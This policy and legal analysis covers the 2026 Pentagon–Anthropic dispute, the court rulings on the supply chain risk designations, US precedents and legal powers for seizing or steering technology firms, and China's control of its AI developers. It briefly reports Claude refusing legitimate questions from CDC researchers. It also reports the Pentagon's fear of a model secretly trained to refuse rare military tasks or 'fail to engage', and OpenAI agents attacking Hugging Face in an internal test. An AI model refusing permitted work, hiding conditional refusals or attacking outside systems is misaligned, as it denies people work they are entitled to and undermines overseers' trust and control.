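OpenAI announced a deal for classified work within hours of Hegseth's post. It claimed the deal prohibited mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. If so, the Pentagon had agreed to terms similar to those it was punishing Anthropic for demanding.

If a contract bans surveillance only as far as current law and Pentagon policy do, the Pentagon can loosen the ban by rewriting its policy, but if the contract contains its own ban, the Pentagon needs the developer's consent to change it. Endrias and Rozenshtein thought that OpenAI's published language might amount to little more than "all lawful use". OpenAI later amended the agreement, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply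 chain risk’*).

Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by May 1 the Pentagon had also agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on classified systems. If officials followed Hegseth's January order, those contracts contain the "any lawful use" clause. Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that he had many other suppliers who had never raised the same concerns.

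### Who should decide

The Pentagon's main argument is that an officer acting within the law should not also need a company's permission. It considers this a matter of accountability, because voters choose the president and Congress sets limits on what the military may do, but nobody elected Amodei. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April that control of military operations belongs to the commander in chief and the department, not to a technology company, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*.

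The Pentagon also has a practical argument. Terms such as "mass surveillance" and "fully autonomous" are vague, and someone has to decide whether a particular operation falls under them. Michael claimed that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. A crew defending a ship against forty drones could not wait for an answer. A staff that used models from five developers might also have to track five lists of forbidden uses.

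Amodei replied that the two restrictions covered broad areas of use and gave Anthropic no role in operational decisions. Lin found no evidence that the company had asked for such a role beyond its usage policy. Still, even a developer that doesn't want a role in operations acquires one when it grants exceptions case by case.

Anthropic's case starts from the commercial norm that a company loses the sale if it will not sell what the buyer wants. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. He told Michael that the proposed limits on autonomous weapons came from knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and that Anthropic was not second-guessing the military's expertise. By the same reasoning, an engine maker that refuses to certify its engine above the altitude where it stalls is not taking command of the aircraft.

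Anthropic argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Without AI, an agency might lawfully hold records of people's travel, purchases and phone calls but have too few staff to combine them for everyone. Lawmakers would then have had little reason to forbid combining them. Two civil liberties groups, ACLU and CDT (2026), also argued in a court brief that current law is inadequate. In addition, government lawyers are usually the first to decide what is lawful, and the public may not learn of their decisions for years.

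Both arguments are serious, and their relative strength depends on how easily the Pentagon can replace the supplier. A restriction works as a veto only if the buyer has no other supplier. Hegseth weakened his own complaint by pointing to his many other suppliers. But Claude had long been the only frontier model on classified networks, so in February no competitor could have replaced it immediately. By the summer, the Pentagon had made agreements with other developers, which weakened its complaint.

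Competition does much less to settle the argument about surveillance. If Anthropic refuses to help monitor Americans and another company agrees, the monitoring goes ahead. One developer's refusal therefore gives citizens little protection unless the others also refuse or Congress changes the law.

### A risk to remove and a product to compel

Within a week, Hegseth threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude on the grounds that it was essential, then expelled the company as dangerous. Endrias and Rozenshtein call these positions incoherent and add that the Pentagon could simply have declined to renew the contract.

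If the danger is that Anthropic will refuse to cooperate, the Pentagon can consistently seek both to compel its cooperation and to exclude it. Compulsion would preserve access while the Pentagon finds a replacement. Even a six-month transition would make sense, because nobody can replace a widely used system immediately.

They are much harder to reconcile if the danger is sabotage. In his four-page memorandum of March 2, which Lin describes as the government's entire rationale, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behavior during a war. An official who believed this would hardly want to force the company to supply more software, or keep using Claude during the strikes on Iran. Yet on March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here."

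The government later backed away from its claim of sabotage. Unrebutted evidence showed that Claude does not change once the Pentagon has installed it and that Anthropic cannot reach it there. The Pentagon can change the model only by installing a new one, which it and its cloud providers test first. The government conceded that Claude is not inherently riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

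The Pentagon still claimed that it could not trust Anthropic's next model, because the company might secretly train it to refuse military tasks. Tests would probably catch frequent refusals but could miss those that occurred only in rare circumstances. At a hearing in July, government lawyers argued that models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate the way it evaluates hardware, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. This difficulty is real, but it also applies to OpenAI's and Google's models.

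### Why the California court ruled for Anthropic

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged the designations in separate courts. In California, it challenged both the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and the orders that Trump and Hegseth had announced on social media. Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Congress passed the law in 2010 because it feared that a globalized technology industry had left military systems open to attack.

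Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled against the government on August 27. She found that Anthropic, which had openly insisted on contract terms, did not meet the definition. She also ruled that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. That ban could have hurt Anthropic far more than losing military sales, because Amazon and Google are Pentagon contractors and supply the computing Anthropic needs to operate.

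Lin also ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and had denied the company a fair process beforehand. She noted that the Pentagon had accepted the two restrictions for two years without calling them a security risk. The first mention of a supply chain risk in the record came after the dispute reached the news, and the government punished Anthropic a day after Amodei's public refusal.

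Hegseth had set the February 27 deadline before Amodei's statement, so the timing is weaker evidence of punishment than it appears. The officials' words are stronger evidence. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memorandum listed the company's growing hostility in the press among the reasons the risk had increased. The scope of the measures also suggests punishment, since a ban on unrelated business would not have made any military system more reliable.

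### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon

Anthropic challenged the other designation, under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. In April, the court refused to suspend it during the war with Iran. The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on June 3. On September 25, 2026, the court upheld the exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao.

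Section 4713 covers the risk that anyone, not only an adversary, may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions to it, take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it, as quoted in the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" must mean something hostile because it ends a list that begins with sabotage. The majority read the word neutrally, as "arrange, operate, or control". By that reading, a developer manipulates its model by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever the developer's reasons. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had acted with "noble intentions", according to RedState, but held that the law does not require bad intent.

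The majority then asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable, and it resolved doubts about the law in the government's favor because national security was at stake. It relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Katsas wrote that because Anthropic could enforce its contract through training, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defense system using Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

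The evidence looks weaker in Lin's account. She describes refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model, and reports that Anthropic worked promptly to fix them. Amodei had also told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the use of its tools in the operation. A court that defers to the defense secretary can find weak evidence sufficient, particularly when it concerns something as hard to inspect as a model.

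The two rulings are compatible on the statutes, since only Section 3252 requires an adversary. The courts disagree more directly about motive. Katsas agreed that Anthropic's public advocacy was protected speech but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term it considered essential. This is more plausible for the exclusion he was reviewing than for the wider boycott that Lin struck down, because a buyer that can't get the terms it wants would normally stop buying, even from a supplier that had kept quiet.

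The majority's treatment of procedure is less convincing. Section 4713 normally gives a company notice and a chance to respond before it is excluded. The majority excused the Pentagon for skipping both steps, reasoning that they would not have changed Hegseth's decision. Under that reasoning, a company gets the least protection when the official has already made up his mind.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that Congress had meant to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

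Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm analysis, raises the question of whether the same reasoning would cover a logistics company that refuses to send employees into a war zone without protection, or a cloud provider that threatens to cut off service over unpaid bills. The defense secretary would still have to find that excluding the company was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but after this ruling a court may do little to check those findings.

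### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to have either the same three judges or the full court reconsider the ruling. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. It also repeated its objections about speech and fair process.

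Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed Anthropic's request for a full-court rehearing on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance. Such rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this one is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on November 20.

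For now, the Pentagon can bar Anthropic's products from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider measures. A defense contractor can generally still use Claude for unrelated business. In mid-October, Steptoe noted that the Pentagon had not yet posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly.

### What dependence gave the Pentagon

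The Pentagon's dependence on Claude gave it a reason to seek control but little power to get it. In February, Hegseth wanted assured access, which he might have been able to compel under the Defense Production Act. He instead excluded Anthropic, which left the company's restrictions in place and took Claude away from the people who had been using it.

Endrias and Rozenshtein saw the combination of threats as the beginning of a "partial nationalization." That describes what officials attempted better than what they achieved, since the designations did not let them direct Anthropic's research, take its weights or decide which models it could release. The June restriction on Fable 5 did affect a release, but it was based on export law.

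Anthropic also depended less on the military than the Pentagon assumed when it threatened the company. Anthropic claims the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, though no court has assessed that figure. Yet it listed its shares on Nasdaq on November 19, and they closed 17 percent above the offer price. The next day, Michael said on CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for war activities, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

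Michael also said that Anthropic forbids using Claude for weapons development. But RedState's account of the September ruling lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic had allowed, so either the company's terms have changed or Michael was exaggerating the disagreement.

The Pentagon had more success with other developers. A developer that wants to sell to the Pentagon now knows it may have to accept the "any lawful use" clause, and could lose more than one contract if it refuses. This pressure is a limited form of soft nationalization, because it works only on companies that want to sell to the military. By excluding Anthropic, the Pentagon also gave up the influence a large customer can have over a developer's next model.

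## Legal powers to take control, and how they were used before

Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act but never used it, so no court has decided whether that law can force a developer to supply a model without its restrictions. No American law plainly lets a president take over a frontier developer. The government has narrower powers, most of which Congress wrote for radio stations, uranium or factories. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) ranked such powers by how useful they would be for overseeing AI. They considered the Defense Production Act, export regulations and emergency economic powers particularly promising, but thought that a robust licensing system would almost certainly need a new law.

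| Power | Who can use it | What it could reach at a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | The president and agencies acting for him | Use of existing models, computing capacity, information about training |
| Export Control Reform Act | The Commerce Department | Chips and weights sent abroad, and perhaps foreigners' use of a model |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The president, after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat | Deals with foreign customers and investors |
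| Communications Act | The president, in war or under threat of war | Networks, and perhaps the data centers on them |
| Atomic Energy Act | The Energy Department | Nuclear weapons information in a model |
| Invention Secrecy Act | The patent office, at a defense agency's request | Patent applications |
| Foreign investment review | A committee of agencies, and finally the president | Foreign ownership stakes |

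### Radio in the First World War

When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, President Woodrow Wilson gave the Navy control of the country's commercial radio stations. He needed no new law, because the Radio Act of 1912 had made every station's license subject to the condition that in war the president could close the station or hand it to a government department, with compensation for the owner. The Navy ran about fifty commercial stations and shut down amateur stations.

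Government control solved a patent problem that the radio manufacturers had not solved themselves. Each company held patents that the others needed, so none could legally build the best possible radio set. The Navy promised to protect its suppliers from patent lawsuits, which let them combine everyone's inventions.

The Navy wanted to keep control of radio after the war, and its secretary, Josephus Daniels, supported a bill to make it a government monopoly. Companies and amateurs opposed the bill, and a House committee shelved it in early 1919. The owners had their stations back by the spring of 1920.

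The Navy also influenced the industry by asking General Electric not to go ahead with a sale of its powerful long-distance transmitters to the British-controlled Marconi company. Naval officers objected because Britain already dominated undersea telegraph cables. In October 1919, General Electric created the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which took over Marconi's American business. RCA limited foreigners to a fifth of its shares and let a naval officer attend board meetings. The government had obtained an American-owned radio company without buying any shares, an early case of soft nationalization.

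The Communications Act of 1934 still lets a president take over or close communications facilities in war or under threat of war. Congress had telegraphs and telephones in mind, though a government lawyer could argue that the law also covers a data center's network connections. Even then, controlling those connections would not give the government control of the AI model weights stored there.

### Atomic energy

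German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and scientists tried to restrict knowledge of it before any government did. The physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues in early 1939 to stop publishing on chain reactions, but a French team published anyway. In 1940, American journals began sending uranium papers to a committee of scientists, which held back the sensitive ones. The US government's first uranium committee had little more than $6,000 to spend on research materials. The Army took charge of the work in the summer of 1942, less than four years after the discovery.

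When the Army began the Manhattan Project, there was no atomic industry to take over, so it hired universities and companies. One was the chemical firm DuPont, which built reactors for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The government was the only customer for a bomb, and no bank or hospital was already using what the contractors made.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made this control permanent and moved it from the Army to a civilian commission. The commission owned all fissionable material, and nobody could patent an atomic weapon. Information about weapons design was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even if that person was a private citizen working without government help.

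Congress reversed part of this in 1954 by letting private companies own reactors under license, because it wanted private investors to help pay for a nuclear power industry. Ten years later, it let companies own the fuel as well, though nuclear weapons stayed entirely under government control.

If a model worked out the design of a nuclear weapon, the Energy Department could claim under the Atomic Energy Act that the answer was secret, and perhaps that the model's weights were too, though no court has tested this. The Act gives the department no power over a model's other capabilities. Atomic energy is a better precedent for controlling chips than for controlling weights, because weights are far easier to copy than a uranium plant.

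### Secret patents and cryptography

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, a defense agency can have the patent office block a patent and forbid the inventor to disclose the invention. A secrecy order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it, and the inventor can claim compensation. In 1978, the patent office imposed one on George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin who had designed an encryption device. He and his university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order. The law gives the government little power over frontier developers, because they can keep their training methods as trade secrets instead of applying for patents.

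Export law, which treated encryption software as a weapon, gave the government a stronger power over cryptography. Companies could sell any encryption in the United States but generally had to limit software sold abroad to 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A computer testing a million a second would try them all in less than 13 days, and in 1995 a French student found one key in about eight days using idle machines. The 128-bit keys that Americans could buy were far too long for any such search.

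The programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program, PGP, in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal authorities investigated him for three years and closed the case without charges. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, sued for the right to publish his own encryption code. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999, though the court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. Foreign companies were already selling strong encryption, and online shops and banks needed it. The Clinton administration took commercial encryption off the arms list in 1996, put it under the Commerce Department, and lifted most of the export limits in January 2000.

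An open-weight model resembles the encryption program PGP, because nobody can stop people from copying it once it is online. The developer of a closed model, however, can keep the weights on a few machines, and a rival can't build its own version on a home computer.

### The steel mills

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies' own managers kept running them. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in June that neither the Constitution nor any law gave Truman the power to do this. Justice Robert Jackson added that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress, which had considered and rejected a general power to seize plants in labor disputes.

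Truman could have used the power to requisition property in the Defense Production Act of 1950, but his lawyers called it too slow. Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. A president who wanted to seize a frontier developer today would therefore have less legal support than Truman had.

One power from that period, in a 1948 law on the military draft, is still in force. It lets the president take possession of a plant that refuses an order for goods that Congress has authorized only for the armed forces. The law fits a missile factory well, but it would be hard to apply to an AI model sold to banks. It might apply more easily to a military version such as Claude Gov, if a court accepted that software counts as goods and a data center counts as a plant.

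### What the Defense Production Act can compel

According to CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century*, the Defense Production Act's reputation as a law for commandeering industry is misleading because the Act contains many powers, some of them quite narrow. It now has three main parts. Title I lets the president put government orders first and direct supplies, Title III lets him pay companies to expand production, and Title VII includes the power to collect information.

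The first use of the Act to regulate AI was mild. President Biden's 2023 order used Title VII to require reporting on training runs, safety test results and the protection of model weights. Republicans still called it overreach, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026). The Title I powers that Hegseth probably had in mind go much further.

If the army only wants Alder, the hypothetical developer whose contracts forbid using its model to choose targets, to handle the army's requests before the banks', Title I clearly allows that. Agencies routinely use this priority power, including for software.

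If the army wants the same model without the ban on targeting, the law is unclear. The government would argue that the weights do not change, so it is asking for an existing product on new terms. Alder would argue that a model without the restrictions is a different product, which it offers to nobody. A Commerce Department regulation lets companies reject orders for things they do not supply, unless the department directs otherwise. The Act lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he finds necessary, and Rozenshtein thinks this broad wording arguably favors the government.

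The government's case is weakest if it wants Alder to retrain the model so that it stops refusing, because that looks like a new product. Rozenshtein's closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, which one federal judge refused to order. But the FBI relied on a weaker law, and the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology.

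Alder would probably obey under protest, because refusal is a crime, and within days ask a court to suspend the order. The threat of an order may also be enough, if a company would rather negotiate than risk a court ruling. Anthropic did not give in, but it had revenue and investors that a smaller developer might lack.

The main powers of the Defense Production Act expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends them again. Trump signed the last extension on September 2 as part of a stopgap budget, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* and American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*. The powers lapsed for several weeks in fall 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts, though they can arguably still place priority orders under existing ones, according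 to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. A few provisions never expire, including one that lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defense with some protection from antitrust law. Trump invoked that provision for munitions in June.

A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to 2031 but limit Title I orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, and by mid-August the Senate had no matching bill. The limit might not restrain a president much, since presidents can declare national emergencies on their own.

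### A foreigner using a model in an American data center

Sending a model's weights to another country is an export, and the Commerce Department can require a license for it. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule requiring one for the most capable closed models, but the Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

In advisory opinions since 2009, the Commerce Department has generally treated remote use of software as a service, not an export, as long as the customer does not receive a copy. A user in Seoul who queries a model in Virginia receives only the answer, not a copy of the model. The answer can itself be an export if it contains controlled technical information, such as unpublished details of a missile engine, but a recipe or a contract summary is not an export.

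Export law also covers some disclosures inside the United States. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in California counts as an export to that person's home country. This rule could apply to a developer's foreign engineers, who may work with weights and training code, but it is harder to apply to chatbot users, who see neither.

The government's best argument for its June order to Anthropic relies on a rule that restricts Americans from supporting certain foreign military intelligence agencies, even when nothing is exported. Providing a model that helped a Chinese intelligence unit could fall under that rule. But the rule applies to particular users, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick required a license for every foreigner. Anthropic settled, so no court considered whether the law authorized the order. The export statute also exempts the Commerce Department from most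 of the ordinary grounds for challenging an agency. Current law is better read as covering weights, controlled technical answers and help for certain foreign users, but not ordinary use by foreigners in general.

Lawmakers also seem to see a gap. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would let the Commerce Department license remote access to controlled equipment such as chips, according to Kasanmascheff in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. The department would need this power less if its existing powers clearly covered remote use. But the bill concerns rented computing, and someone would still have to argue that it covers a chatbot running on those chips.

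The president could also try to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets him block transactions with foreigners after he declares an emergency over a threat from abroad. It does not cover a sale from an American developer to an American customer, and it exempts "information or informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The Supreme Court recently refused to let Trump use this law for tariffs.

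### Compensation, free speech and shares

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, normally at market value. Anthropic was valued in May at $965 billion, nearly two thirds of the record $1.5 trillion defense budget the administration has been seeking, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. Only Congress can provide that much money.

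Taking a copy of the weights could be much cheaper, but the price would be hard to set. Unlike an owner whose truck the army takes, Alder could go on selling its model after the army copied the weights, and its loss would depend on who else got the copy. The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that trade secrets can be property, so Alder would probably have a claim.

xAI has already tried this argument against a milder rule, a California law that makes developers publish a general description of their training data. It sued, calling the law a taking of trade secrets. According to Lawfare, a federal court refused to suspend the law in March 2026 because xAI had not shown that such general disclosures threatened any secret, and the company appealed. A demand for full training records or the weights themselves would be easier to challenge. If the government only delayed a release, the company would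 usually have a weak claim, because courts rarely order compensation when a regulation lowers the value of a business without taking it over.

The First Amendment also limits what the government can order. It is most relevant to forced retraining, whose legality Rozenshtein considers unsettled. If a developer's choices about what its model refuses are like an editor's choices, an order to remove the refusals would compel speech. But courts can allow the government to restrict speech when the danger seems great enough. In 1979, a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information.

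The government can avoid many of these disputes by buying shares from a willing company. In August 2025, it acquired about 10 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants that Congress had already approved for chip factories. It took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. When a Japanese company bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the government instead received a single "golden share", which carries a veto over decisions such as closing plants or moving the headquarters. It could demand this because foreign takeovers need its approval on national security grounds. A golden share in a frontier developer could include a veto over model releases.

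### Bills after the November elections

The main bill that mentions nationalization is the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal. It would require the Energy Department to suggest options to Congress for dealing with superintelligence, including "potential nationalization", but would not itself nationalize anything.

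The bill's immediate effect would be to require developers of the largest models to take part in a federal testing program. The department could demand code, weights and training data, according to PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Fines would start at $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill has been in committee since September 2025. Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft of a broad federal AI law contains a similar evaluation program.

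The AI Kill Switch Act goes further toward control of operations. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a system after a serious incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems offered to outsiders and excludes incidents during structured testing. It might therefore not have applied to the attack that preceded it, in which OpenAI's agents, using an unreleased model, attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

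A third proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would set federal rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports. In November, its Democratic sponsor published a revised outline that would let states keep stricter laws.

Democrats won both chambers in November, with margins of at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republican votes. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives, based on the thresholds in Akin's *A Political Shakeup* (2026). Hearings are expected first, and many proposals may not become law before the 2028 elections, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January has to start again.

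Limits on chips could become law sooner, because members of both parties want to add them to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed for 65 years in a row. Congress may tighten control of chips while control of models still depends mostly on old laws and voluntary promises.

### What a seizure would capture

If the federal government took over an AI developer, it would control its offices, code and model weights, but it might not control the computers the company uses. Anthropic, for example, rents much of its computing from Amazon and Google, so a government that seized Anthropic would also need those companies to keep the machines running.

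If the government took control of an AI company, the researchers would be free to leave. The Defense Production Act excludes employment contracts from the orders a president can impose, and the Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labor. Officials could hold departing staff to secrecy agreements and limit what they share with foreigners, but could not compel them to do good research. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and the board took him back within days. Staff who had just lost valuable shares to the government might be at least as willing to leave.

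Part of what they know is practical skill that they have never written down. jhallard emphasizes this tacit knowledge. For example, an engineer may know from experience which odd reading during a training run means the run will fail in a week. A new team could work this out again, but each failed attempt might occupy thousands of chips.

How much this matters depends on what the government wants. Running the current model on a military network requires the weights, enough chips and a small team. But even the NSA reportedly had Anthropic engineers help it adapt Mythos. A seized model would also lose its lead within months as open-weight models caught up. The government would need most of the researchers to develop a successor.

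A government can own an entire weapons program and still lack the people to run it, as the United States found with nuclear weapons. Many scientists left Los Alamos when the war ended, and the civilian commission that took over in 1947 found almost no bombs ready to use. The laboratory recovered because the government offered interesting work and had no domestic competitor. A seized AI developer would have several domestic competitors that could hire its staff, unless the government seized them too.

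Seizure would be most useful for stopping a developer, since switching off a model takes little expertise. It would be a poor way to get ahead of rivals unless the staff supported it. DuPont's engineers worked willingly on the atomic bomb during a world war. Steel managers could follow their usual routines when the government seized the mills in 1952, but frontier research has no such routine.

### Whether strategic technologies always end up under state authority

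Some strategic technologies with civilian uses have come under only ordinary regulation, the kind that also applies to businesses such as restaurants. People who expect nationalization sometimes claim that every such technology has ended up under state authority, which is true only if "authority" includes this kind of regulation. The Cairo Review similarly argues that the word "nationalization" can obscure the real question about control.

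If authority means ownership or direct command, the US government had it over radio for about three years and never had it over commercial cryptography. It has had the most authority over atomic energy, yet private companies now own most American nuclear power plants. The US military and space programs bought nearly all of the first integrated circuits, but the manufacturers stayed private and soon had far more civilian customers than military ones.

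The government took direct control of radio and the atomic bomb during wartime, and both times it had unusual advantages. Radio stations already held licenses that allowed a takeover, and the bomb had no civilian market. Control weakened when companies wanted the technology back, when the government needed private investment, or when foreigners could supply the same technology. A court ruling added to the pressure to loosen control of cryptography.

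Frontier AI already has a large civilian market and foreign competitors, as cryptography did in the 1990s, which makes lasting state ownership less likely than the atomic example suggests. Unlike cryptography, it needs scarce chips and huge data centers, which give a government something physical to control. The nearest precedent for state influence without ownership is probably RCA, a private company that the Navy helped to create and kept in American hands. But RCA and its partners became so dominant that the Justice Department sued them in 1930 for restraining competition.

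## China and states without frontier developers

China's best-known AI developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, are not state-owned. The government influences them through permits, state customers, computing power and the Communist Party, an approach The Cairo Review calls "state steering". This influence gives Beijing less reason to take a company over. Britain, Japan and the EU countries have little such power over the frontier models they use, because nearly all the developers are in the United States or China.

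### How China directs its developers

Since August 2023, companies in China have had to pass a security assessment and register their models before offering a chatbot to the public. Local regulators approve services in small batches. Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) lists three newly registered services in Shanghai in June 2026 and two in Beijing in July. The assessment deals largely with forbidden content, such as political statements the Party rejects, and services that are not open to the public are exempt. Registration therefore lets the state decide which chatbots are released to the public but has little bearing on military ones.

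The company also needs customers, and many of the largest are state-owned. According to The Cairo Review, the agency that supervises companies owned by the central government wants them to invest more in computing and support open-source AI. A developer that ignores official priorities can lose these customers without breaking any law. The Pentagon puts similar pressure on its suppliers through its "any lawful use" clause.

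American export limits have made computing power scarce in China. The best chip that Chinese buyers can get under license is Nvidia's second-tier H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. The shortage gives Beijing more control over developers, because those that can't buy enough chips may have to rent time in data centers that the state helps run. China's latest five-year plan covers government purchases of computing services, leasing, and a national system for monitoring and distributing capacity. Officials can therefore speed up or slow down individual developers without giving them orders about their research.

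Large private companies in China usually have a Party committee, which gives officials an informal way to make their wishes known. The state sometimes also buys a token stake. In 2021, a state-backed investor bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and got a seat on its board. The US government's stake of about 10 percent in Intel did not come with a board seat.

Travel and investment limits help keep people and technology in China. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and founders to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. In January 2026, the commerce ministry said it would review Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, so moving abroad does not necessarily free a company from Chinese oversight. A US government advisory in late November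 warned that China might also stop some managers and employees of foreign companies from entering or leaving the country, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

Outsiders can read registration notices and tenders but not the minutes of Party committees, so they can only guess how closely officials direct any one developer.

### Military use of Chinese models

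The Cairo Review claims there is no evidence that Chinese AI developers have been deeply involved in their country's military industry, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI. Public records show, however, that the Chinese military is interested in their models. In October 2025, Reuters reported finding a dozen military tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek. It also described a self-driving military vehicle that Norinco, a state arms maker, said was powered by DeepSeek. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. But the tenders show only what military units want to buy, and the researchers were describing their own test.

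CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers military AI of all kinds, including drones and image recognition. It examines 2,857 notices of AI-related military contracts awarded in 2023 and 2024. Nearly three quarters of the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts reported no state ownership. Private companies therefore do a lot of military AI work in China, though most of them do not train frontier models.

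These findings are compatible with The Cairo Review's claim, because a supplier can download DeepSeek's weights and build a military product without the developer's help or knowledge. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese military researchers had already done this with an American model, adapting Meta's Llama into a tool called ChatBIT although Meta's terms prohibited military use. An unnamed US official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was willingly supporting China's military and intelligence services, but Reuters could not verify this.

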